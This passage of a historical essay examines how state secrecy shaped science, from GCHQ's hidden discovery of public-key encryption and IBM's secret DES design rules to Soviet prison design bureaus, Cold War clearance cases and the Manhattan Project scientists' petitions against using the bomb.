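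He was weak in number theory, so he left the practical version to others, who made little progress for more than three years. Then in 1973 GCHQ hired Clifford Cocks, who had just abandoned a doctorate in number theory. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalls that his mentor described the problem to him and he worked out a solution at home that evening. His solution was essentially RSA. A couple of months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different scheme, and then a neater one. In the neater scheme, two people agree publicly on a number *x* and a large number *q*, and each chooses a secret number, *a* or *b*. They exchange the remainders of *x*ᵃ and *x*ᵇ after division by *q*. Each raises the remainder he receives to his own secret power and divides by *q* again, so both get the remainder of *x*ᵃᵇ, which they can use as an ordinary key.

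At Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key encryption in June 1976 and the same scheme as Williamson's second that November. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute that followed, the NSA accepted that they had done this without access to classified material. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, at MIT, had their system by April 1977.

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Secret lead |
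|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | Over six years |
| A working method using primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | Over three years |
| Key exchange using powers | After January 1974, written up in August 1976 | November 1976 | Between three months and nearly three years |
| Digital signatures | None known | 1976 | None |
| Differential cryptanalysis (explained below) | By 1974 | 1990 | About sixteen years |

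GCHQ was first on most of the list, but it took forty-six months to get from Ellis's proof to a working method using primes. The open researchers took ten months to make the same advance. Cocks solved the problem in an evening, which suggests that the delay was mostly in getting it to someone with the right training. Any number theorist could read Diffie and Hellman's paper, whereas only the few people on GCHQ's staff could learn of the problem there, and some of them thought the idea was crazy. This is a single case, and Cocks might have joined a year earlier or never, so the ratio of nearly five to one deserves little weight.

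### What each side did with it

GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the method and considered building it, but decided that the special hardware it needed would be too slow and too expensive, given that the aim was to save money on distributing keys. Cocks thinks this was the right decision at the time.

The academics reached people who had other uses in mind. When *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one. Cocks learned of the rediscovery by chance, from the magazine. Public-key methods now protect most online shopping and banking.

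The security expert Bruce Schneier (1998) argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ found the mathematics but "never understood its significance". Soldiers communicate within a hierarchy that can hand out keys, so they seldom need to talk securely to strangers. In his view, the British neither saw that their idea solved the problem of managing keys nor thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message.

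Schneier seems to be wrong about the keys, because Ellis and Cocks both describe them as the reason for the work. He has a better case on signatures. In December 1977, more than a year after Diffie and Hellman published the idea of a digital signature, Ellis wrote that many colleagues feared impersonation would make the method unusable. The first American military device to use public-key encryption, a secure telephone called the STU-III, also came only in the 1980s.

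GCHQ kept its priority secret until December 1997. Ellis, who had died a month earlier, had written his account in 1987. He held that cryptographers should reveal their secrets only when keeping them could bring no further benefit. Secrecy seems to have brought little benefit after 1977, when anyone could read the mathematics in a library. GCHQ's immediate reason for disclosure was that Cocks was about to give a public talk on cryptography, and it expected the audience to ask awkward questions.

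Publication in 1973 would probably have given academics a three-year head start on the follow-on research. Most people would not have noticed, because few computers were connected and the calculations were slow.

### A secret about breaking codes

Differential cryptanalysis is a method of attack, so hiding it had a clearer military purpose. Its history is closely linked to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 and the American government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, mixing it with a 56-bit key and passing pieces of the result through small substitution tables.

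An attacker can't trace one message far through DES, because every round mixes in unknown key bits. So the attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks the difference. Suppose two pieces of text are 1011 and 1001, which differ only in the third bit. Adding the key 0110 means flipping each bit where the key has a 1, which gives 1101 and 1111. These still differ only in the third bit, as they would with any key.

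The substitution tables then change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. An attacker who encrypts enough pairs can find some whose differences followed a predicted path through the rounds, and work back from them to the key.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, published the method around 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He and his colleagues at IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and designed the tables to defeat it. One of their rules ensured that no predicted change at a table had more than a one in four chance of occurring. If a path involves twenty tables, and the chances are roughly independent, it succeeds at most about once in a trillion attempts. Biham and Shamir's best attack needed about 160 trillion chosen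 messages.

After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith says publication would have weakened the American advantage over other countries, and he may well be right. Academics used related methods to break versions of FEAL, a cipher designed by the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, in 1988 and 1990. Its designers would presumably have made different choices if IBM had published in 1974. The secrecy therefore probably helped American eavesdroppers and left companies that relied on FEAL less secure.

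Secrecy also damaged trust in a good cipher. Because nobody would explain the tables, outside experts suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) rejected that charge, but reported that the NSA had convinced IBM to accept a shorter key. Citing declassified records, Corrigan-Gibbs adds that the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that 56 was a compromise. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key left an attacker with 1/256 as many to try as a 64-bit key.

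The critics were therefore wrong about the tables, but they were right that the key was too short. The committee reported that most scientists thought DES would be adequate for five to ten years, a reasonable estimate. DES remained in use for much longer, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

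### Colossus

An earlier British secret was Colossus, a computer that engineers built during the Second World War to help break "Tunny", the cipher that protected messages between the German High Command and its army groups. Randell's *The COLOSSUS* reports that the first machine was working in 1943 and had 1,500 electronic valves, the switches that computers used before transistors. When the war ended, the authorities dismantled eight of the ten machines, according to *Did Turing collaborate on the Colossus?* in Communications of the ACM. Design papers were also burnt, according to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*.

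The British government released the first photographs of Colossus in October 1975. Until then, histories of computing usually began with ENIAC, an American machine made public in 1946. A transcript from the Computer History Museum (2017) shows that even after the release, Allen Coombs, one of the Colossus engineers, was unsure whether he could quote from books on open sale.

Secrecy about Colossus may have held back British computing. The machine had shown that a computer with well over a thousand valves could run reliably, which many engineers doubted. But its builders could not use it to win over customers or investors, and other British engineers could not study the design.

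But the people were free to move, and some took their knowledge with them. According to the Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust, Max Newman, who had been involved with Colossus, went to Manchester, where he worked with two engineers from wartime radar research. In June 1948 Manchester ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory. Cambridge had a practical machine of this kind running by May 1949. Its designer, Maurice Wilkes, had learned from open American lectures in 1946.

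By then ENIAC had also shown publicly that large valve machines worked. The hard problem after the war was memory, and Colossus offered little help with it because it did not store its programs. Secrecy therefore probably did little harm to British research. The harm to industry is harder to estimate, since a company in 1946 might have invested sooner if it had known that Britain had already built ten such machines. But Britain's later decline in computing owed much to money and the size of the American market, which earlier publicity would not have changed.

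### How the NSA tried to restrain open work

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the professional society that published Hellman's papers. He gave only his home address and warned that publishing on cryptography might break the laws on exporting weapons. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. Hellman's students were due to present papers at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him but "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman presented the students' papers himself, because a professor could better survive a long court case.

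The government next used secrecy orders on patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one in spring 1978 for an encryption device, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). He faced the same penalties as wartime inventors if he described the device to anyone but federal agents. Three inventors in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler. The NSA's research and communications security staff had advised against the Seattle order, and one official noted that so much of the technology was already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". But the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security", according to an NSA document quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). After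 protests and press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the Seattle order in October.

Inman also had a law drafted that would have let a government board restrict cryptographic research for up to five years. Neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted it. In 1979 he took the unusual step of arguing his case in public, and asked academics to talk to him.

The agencies argued that open research would give foreign governments codes that the NSA could not break and alert them to weaknesses in the ones they had. They said it might also endanger American codes, which stay in service for decades. In 1982 the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. Hellman replied that businesses increasingly depended on computers and needed protection that the government was not providing. In a memo to Stanford's lawyer he accepted that secrecy had helped the Allies in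 the Second World War, but argued that weak commercial cryptography was now a threat to national security. He had also asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but it would not tell him.

The two sides settled in 1981 on voluntary review. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. By the time of Wallerstein's study, the NSA had reviewed roughly 46 papers and objected to two, and the authors resolved both cases with the agency. Davida, the only dissenter on the committee that designed the scheme, feared that it would lead to compulsory review. It never did, and the scheme broke down after about a decade, which Inman attributed to the rapid growth in uses for cryptography. Like Gregory Breit's panel in 1940, the scheme began in a small field. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers and fewer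 than a hundred papers a year, and doubted that the scheme would suit other sciences.

The NSA had more influence over money and products. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation, which funds American academic research, that proposals by Adleman and Rivest could harm national security. It suggested that the two researchers contact the NSA about support. Both eventually got grants from the foundation. The NSA had not objected to Rivest's earlier grant, which paid for work on RSA, because he had worded the proposal too generally for the NSA's reviewers to see the threat.

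Export law also treated encryption as a weapon. For much of the 1990s, the only encryption products American companies could easily get permission to export had short keys, typically 40 bits. DES allows 65,536 times as many keys. The government relaxed most of these rules in 2000, but some of the weak ciphers stayed in software long afterwards. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many websites and browsers use them.

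### Whose fears came true?

An NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, warned in 1979 that "many dangers lie ahead" as the world learned about cryptography. Bomgardner concludes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, a retrospective for the NSA's own history centre, that the agency kept doing its job successfully. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he expected, so the damage was less than he had feared.

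That is informative, coming from the man who raised the alarm, but outsiders cannot check it because the evidence on what the NSA can read is classified. It also mainly covers the early decades. Strong encryption is now standard on phones and websites, so Kibler may have been right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed.

Hellman was clearly right about commerce. Inman said that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly the academics could supply systems to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He mentioned the theft of design data for the F-35, an American fighter jet. The NSA moved in the mid-1990s from delaying private encryption to helping with it, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). But in the 2000s it also promoted a standard algorithm that its code-breakers could defeat.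 Critics of DES had wrongly suspected this kind of trick thirty years earlier.

Hellman was less proud of how he had reached his position. He admitted that in the heat of the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and thought instead about the impact he could have. He later watched a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they kept working after Germany's defeat, and recognised in himself the same habit of finding reasons for what he already wanted to do. He said he would still do most of it again.

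## How did secret programmes change scientists' lives and careers?

The cryptographers who quarrelled with the NSA worked for universities, so they could refuse its requests and keep their jobs. Scientists inside a secret programme could not refuse as easily, because the state employed them and could bar them from their field or, in the Soviet Union, imprison them.

### How the bomb project found its people

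Recruiters had to persuade most of the leading American physicists who came to Los Alamos. When Oppenheimer recruited a group from Princeton, Henry Smyth, the head of its physics department, complained to James Conant about losing his best people. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History recounts that Conant then began getting the agreement of department heads and laboratory directors before Oppenheimer approached a scientist. If the scientist hesitated, Conant or Groves wrote to tell him how much the war effort needed his sacrifice, though some still refused.

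Recruits could also set conditions. Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to serve as army officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that military discipline would make it hard for scientists to tell a superior he was wrong. The Army postponed the change and never made it. Bacher wrote in his acceptance letter that it would also serve as his resignation, effective the day Los Alamos became a military laboratory.

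Such recruiting emptied university departments. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, three-quarters of Princeton's 1941 physics staff worked on the atomic bomb.

Younger men had less choice, because they could be drafted. Stone (2026), in *‘The Danger Lies in the Future’*, writes that neither scientists nor science students had a general exemption from military service. Roosevelt had opposed deferring students for fear that young men would use college to avoid the war. According to *Scientists in uniform*, an article on the Los Alamos soldiers, the bomb project was also reluctant to ask local draft boards to spare its workers, because it could not reveal what they did. When the boards started taking fathers and men in essential jobs in late 1943, Oppenheimer predicted disaster. By the end of the war the project had processed more than 60,000 deferment actions, though one man may account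 for several. But in February 1944 the War Department banned deferments for its contractors' employees under 22, and the draft took some of the youngest civilian scientists.

The Army sent soldiers with technical training to the laboratories through its Special Engineer Detachment, which included the men who ran Feynman's card machines. The Y-12 National Security Complex says the detachment began with 334 men in May 1943, and that 42 per cent of the Los Alamos workforce wore an Army uniform at the height of the war effort. The Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* counts over 3,000 members by 1945, with 1,800 at Los Alamos. A conference abstract, *SED Alumni*, says there were never more than a few hundred at Los Alamos, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. According to Spivey's *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* (2025), about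 29 per cent of the detachment had college degrees.

Some soldiers posted to Los Alamos began scientific careers there. One of them, Val Fitch, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1980, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Sailor in the Los Alamos Navy*.

### Refugees under suspicion

Many of the people who had pressed for a bomb were refugees. Mosaic's *The Jewish Nucleus of the Second World War's Atomic Drama* (2021) argues that Jews from Central and Eastern Europe were the impetus behind the American project, and the roles of Szilard, Wigner, Teller, Peierls and Frisch make that plausible.

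Security officers distrusted émigré scientists. A 1940 Army intelligence report advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, and described Szilard, who was Jewish, as pro-German. Groves tried to have Szilard interned as an enemy alien in the autumn of 1942, but the Secretary of War refused. The National Counterintelligence Center says that officials often ran a second, more thorough check on scientists who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control. But the project was so short of trained people that its leaders weighed the risk against what each person could contribute.

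In Britain, Frisch was officially an enemy alien, so he could not join the secret radar work his colleagues at Birmingham were doing. This exclusion was fortunate because it left him free to think about uranium.

Suspicion of foreigners had some basis, since Fuchs, one of the Los Alamos spies, was a refugee. But Hall and Greenglass, who also spied there, were born in New York, so a check aimed at foreigners would have missed them. Three cases are too few to estimate how often either group spied.

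After the war, the US government became more willing to overlook a foreign scientist's past. Hagmann (2023) reports in *Physicists as reparations?* that it brought thousands of scientists from Europe to the United States. They included Nazi scientists, and Stone says the government recruited them partly to keep their knowledge from the Soviet Union.

### A lost generation, then a glut

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush estimated in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the National Science Foundation, 2023) that the war had kept students from earning about 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology. He expected a shortfall of about 17,000 advanced degrees by 1955, because training a scientist to doctoral level takes at least six years from entering college.

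A 1947 White House report, which Stone quotes, put the loss lower, at 90,000 bachelors and 5,000 doctors of science. The estimate assumed that pre-war trends would have continued. American universities had awarded nearly 1,900 science doctorates in 1941, so 5,000 was more than two and a half years' output. Most of these students had gone to fight or to work in ordinary war jobs, so the loss was mainly due to the war, and secret research accounts for only part of it.

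The war also interrupted the research of trained scientists. Soon afterwards, Rabi called it a "vulgar error" to think the war had produced great advances in science. In Time's *Science Detour*, he says that a physicist returning to his subject had no vast literature to catch up on, because his own dusty files held virtually the last words written on it.

By the time of the Korean War, the government had gone to the other extreme and was deferring many college students from the draft, on the grounds that a trained scientist was worth more to national defence than another soldier. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) recounts that Smyth, by then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave speeches describing scientific manpower as a tool of war to be stockpiled and rationed like rubber. But Smyth also warned, in his Physics Today article *Manpower*, that the United States might turn itself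 into a totalitarian society in the course of winning a war.

Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, measured the postwar growth in American physics doctorates. At the pace of the 1930s, the number awarded each year would have taken eighteen years to double. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, growing more than elevenfold. Some of that was recovery from the wartime low, but the growth continued. The number of American institutions awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

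Part of the boom rested on a misleading statistic. In the 1950s officials and journalists repeated that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The figure came from a careful study by Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, who had included many warnings about it. It combined engineering, agriculture and health, left out science and mathematics, and counted many correspondence students. DeWitt's own tables showed the United States ahead two to one in physics. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the supposed gap helped to pass a law that funded about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. American universities had been awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

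Kaiser compares the result to a speculative bubble. Physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47 per cent by 1980, as the government cut defence and education spending and ended draft deferments for graduate students. At one 1971 meeting, 1,053 physicists registered to compete for 53 jobs. They could easily have included people who chose physics in 1965 because they were told the country needed physicists.

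The boom also drew on a narrower range of people. Kaiser says in his lecture that women earned about a sixth of American undergraduate physics degrees in the 1930s, but only about 4 per cent in the decades after the war.

### Did military money bend physics?

The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of this research. Kaiser's lecture cites the historian Paul Forman's figures for basic physics, where funding grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from just before the war. In 1949, 96 per cent of that funding came from defence-related agencies, including the commission. By 1954 the share was 98 per cent, although Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

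In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Forman argued that this money turned physics towards techniques and devices that the military could use. Physicists thought they were still choosing their own problems, but in his view they had lost control of their discipline. Daniel Kevles, another historian, disagreed in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990). He argued that physicists had helped to decide what national security required. He also objected that one can't call physics distorted without knowing what undistorted physics would have looked like.

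Research at Columbia University shows why the dispute is hard to settle. The university's Radiation Laboratory was founded during the war to develop radar tubes. Afterwards the Army paid it $250,000 a year to continue microwave research, enough at the time for a staff of twenty and nearly as many graduate students, according to Optica, the society for optical science. Charles Townes, who worked there, wanted shorter waves to study molecules, while the military wanted them for radar and communications. In 1954 his group demonstrated the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Forman could cite this case because the Army got the kind of physics it was paying for, but Kevles could also cite it because Townes did the physics he wanted to do.

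Better evidence would come from cases where the sponsor and the scientist wanted different things. The Atomic Energy Commission built huge particle accelerators with no obvious use in weapons, which supports Kevles, although the commission might later have needed the people who trained on them. Forman's case depends on what physicists would have studied with other funding, and there are few records of that. He is probably right that military money made some subjects grow much faster than others. It is harder to show that physicists would have preferred a different mix of subjects, since many had come back from the war interested in electronics.

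### Prison design bureaus

Soviet engineers faced much cruder control. From around 1930 the secret police put some arrested specialists to work in prison design bureaus, later known as *sharashkas*. The system expanded in the late 1930s, after Stalin's purges had sent many engineers to the camps.

Andrei Tupolev, the Soviet Union's best-known aircraft designer, was arrested in October 1937 on false charges of sabotage and spying. The police later put him in charge of a design team in a Moscow prison bureau. By later accounts, they asked him to list the specialists he needed, and he tried to name only people already under arrest so that he would not send anyone else to prison. Leonid Kerber, an engineer imprisoned there, wrote in his memoir *Stalin's Aviation Gulag* that the inmates had decent food, clean beds and a caged exercise yard on the roof, and that they supervised free employees,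 who went home in the evening.

Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, was arrested in June 1938. Interrogators beat him, and he spent months at a gold mine in the Kolyma region of the Far East, where he lost many of his teeth to scurvy. In 1940 he was moved to the prison bureau where Tupolev was designing a bomber. He then worked on rocket engines in another prison bureau until his release in 1944. He later led the teams that launched Sputnik and put the first person into space. The state kept his name secret until he died in 1966, so for most of his career he received none of the public credit that Merton thought scientists worked for.

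The prison bureaus produced good aircraft. Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2 bomber there, and another group of prisoners designed the Pe-2, which the Soviet Union built in larger numbers than any other bomber of the war. But these men had been designing aircraft before their arrest, so it would be fair to compare their work in prison with what they would have done if the police had left them alone. The purge also killed people who never reached a prison bureau. Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, two leaders of the institute where Korolev worked on rockets, were shot in January 1938. A prisoner in a *sharashka* had good reason to work hard, since the alternative was a labour camp, but also to avoid proposing anything that might fail.

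The Soviet Union continued to force scientists and engineers to work on secret projects after the war. In October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than two thousand German specialists, many of them rocket and aircraft engineers, and sent them east with their families. Prisoners also worked on secure telephones at Marfino, a prison bureau near Moscow. One of them was Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who based his novel *The First Circle* on the experience. Most of the prison bureaus closed after Stalin died in 1953.

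### Closed cities

To build the bomb, the Soviet state relied more on privilege and isolation. In 1946 it chose Sarov, a small town about 400 kilometres east of Moscow, for Yulii Khariton's weapons laboratory. Officials fenced the town off, removed it from maps and eventually gave it the code name Arzamas-16. Nine other closed nuclear cities followed, including one for plutonium production at Ozersk in the Urals.

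Outsiders needed a permit to enter the Soviet Union's closed nuclear cities, such as Ozersk. In the early years most residents could not leave even for a holiday. In return they got better housing, higher pay and shops with food that was scarce elsewhere. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown compares Ozersk with Richland, the American town beside the Hanford plutonium works. In her account, people in both towns traded some freedom for comfort and security, though workers in Richland could quit and move away. Many residents of the Soviet cities came to value the fences and opposed removing them after the Soviet Union collapsed.

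Work on the bomb may also have given Soviet physicists some protection from ideology. In August 1948 Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics, and geneticists lost their jobs and laboratories. Party philosophers planned a meeting for March 1949 to attack relativity and quantum mechanics in a similar way, but it was cancelled. David Holloway reports a story in which Kurchatov told Beria that the bomb could not be built without those theories. Historians cannot be sure that this is why the meeting was cancelled, but geneticists had no comparable argument to make.

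### Secret journals

American weapons scientists had more freedom, but they too needed a way to win recognition for work they could not publish openly. Peter Westwick's *Secret Science* (2000), a study of the Atomic Energy Commission's national laboratories, describes how the laboratories built a secret scientific community, with classified journals and conferences where people with clearances could present results, criticise each other and compete. Oppenheimer's weekly colloquium had done something similar for one laboratory, but the journals and conferences covered the whole country.

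This restored much of what Merton thought publication provided. An engineer with a better reactor design could earn a reputation among the people best able to judge it, and a rival at another laboratory could find mistakes in it. But those people all depended on the same sponsor. The system also made it harder to leave, because a university considering hiring a weapons physicist could not read most of what he had written.

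### Losing a clearance

Officials can end a scientist's career by withdrawing their security clearance, without proving a crime. In the early Cold War, theoretical physicists were the scientists most often targeted. Kaiser (2007), in *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, counts more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954, all connected in some way to Oppenheimer.

The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, when he no longer ran a laboratory but still advised the government. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The charges covered his communist associations before the war, which Groves had known about when he cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, and his opposition in 1949 to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The commission's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to see, and the FBI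 had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In June the commission agreed by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting, a day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire. Groves testified that he had been right to clear Oppenheimer during the war, but would not do so under the rules of 1954. Those rules left much less room for putting speed first, as he had in 1943. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

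Oppenheimer kept his post as director of a research institute in Princeton. The government lost an experienced adviser, and other scientists learned that their advice could later count against them, though it is hard to say how many kept quiet as a result.

Qian Xuesen's case did more obvious damage to American interests. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called the affair the stupidest thing the country ever did. Qian came from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the American air force on rockets during the war. In June 1950 the government withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed he had been a communist in the 1930s, which he denied. Unable to continue much of his work, he prepared to go back to China. Officials seized his luggage, detained him for about two weeks and kept him in the country for five years, until most of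 the secrets he knew would be out of date. He left in September 1955, after negotiations that also involved Americans held in China, and from 1956 he led the development of Chinese missiles.

China would very probably have built missiles without Qian. Its first ballistic missile, which flew in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one, built with help from Soviet engineers, and by then Qian had been away from secret American work for a decade. But the Soviet advisers left that year, and China had few other rocket engineers. Qian had helped to run a large research programme and could train more. He might have left California even if he had kept his clearance, since he had family in China, but the American government removed his main reason to stay.

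### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It soon included academics accused of hiding links with Chinese institutions, even though most of them did unclassified research. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the roughly 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though that share was bound to change because some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. Several prosecutions of professors failed. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative the following month.

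The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran a parallel campaign through universities instead of courts. Science magazine reported in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs.

The effects went beyond those accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People who were worried may have been more likely to answer, and there was no earlier survey to compare with. Harassment of Asian Americans during the pandemic probably added to the fear. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also have stayed.

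A study of publications avoids some of these problems. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Ruixue Jia and colleagues followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began in 2018, the first group became less productive relative to the second, particularly when the researchers accounted for the papers' impact. The drop was larger in fields that had depended more on NIH money, which suggests the investigations were at least partly responsible. Pandemic travel restrictions may have hurt work with China more than work with other countries, but they would not obviously have hit NIH-funded fields hardest.

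## What did secrecy do to safety, dissent and the decision to stop?

The United States built the atomic bomb because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued. A programme can change course only if someone learns that the facts have changed and can tell the people with the power to act, and secrecy can hinder both.

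### When the German bomb disappeared

In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush that Germany might have fission bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no serious progress. Groves agreed that a German attack was unlikely, but wrote in January 1944 that he could not treat the matter as settled while any real doubt remained.

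The doubt shrank that November, when the Alsos mission, a team of American scientists and intelligence officers following the Allied armies, reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read German physicists' papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Years later he called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. He was less sure at the time, and Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies captured Germany's uranium and physicists.

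Groves and a few senior officials knew what Alsos had found, but the scientists in Chicago apparently did not. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (June 1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that until the last day of the war in Europe they had lived "in constant apprehension" of what the Germans might achieve. One of them was Leo Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the project because he feared a German bomb. The scientists did not need to know about the German programme to design a reactor, so under Groves's rule there was no reason to tell them.

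Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, did find out. He told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who wrote about him in The New York Review of Books, that James Chadwick, the head of the group, had passed on the news. Rotblat asked to leave. He had already been shaken in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. (That remark rests on Rotblat's memory forty years later.)

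Security officers then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that he easily showed this was invented, though he had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Bernstein says officials threatened Rotblat with arrest. Rotblat's colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

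As far as anyone knows, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project because the German danger had passed. He was ordered to keep quiet, so his colleagues could not consider his example, but the order probably changed few minds. By then many people at Los Alamos had realised that Germany would not be the target. Rotblat said that some stayed to see whether the theory worked, others because the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how the bomb would be used.

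### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Scientists in Chicago had finished their main work and had more time to think about what came next. James Franck chaired a committee of seven that completed its report on 11 June 1945. The committee argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, whether by secrecy or by buying up uranium. It thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union took four. It also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it hard to persuade the world that America could be trusted to help abolish such weapons. The committee suggested first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

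The Franck Report also had an argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States would gain by delaying it, and rivals would be slower to join while they still had to guess whether the bomb worked. Stalin's response to Hiroshima showed that this was a shrewd point.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Compton added a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Stimson may never have read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of it, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

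Szilard and sixty-nine colleagues then petitioned Truman on 17 July, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. They did not ask him to stop the project or rule out using the bomb altogether. Gest, who had signed a similar petition at Oak Ridge and later went through the archive file, estimates in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that about 150 people signed this petition, its earlier version or similar ones.

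Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, and he gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima. An assistant filed it, and Truman, who was abroad, never saw it. In a memorandum the following May, an Army captain explained that the responsible officials had already settled the question, and that scientists had been able to express their views through a scientific panel.

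This was partly true. The panel had told Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, that scientists disagreed about using the bomb. But the panel's four members (J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence) favoured military use, so the dissenters relied on people who disagreed with them to present their case.

Nichols also told Groves that the scientists' papers generally supported the plans for using the bomb. He cited a poll at Chicago in which 15 per cent chose whatever use was militarily most effective, and 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. In 1960 a magazine added the 46 per cent to those who preferred a demonstration in America, and reported that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration first. In a 1987 book, Nichols instead added the 46 per cent to the 15 per cent and counted 61 per cent in favour of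 military use. Either total is arguable, but Nichols wrote to Groves in secret in July 1945, so nobody who had answered the poll could challenge his reading of it.

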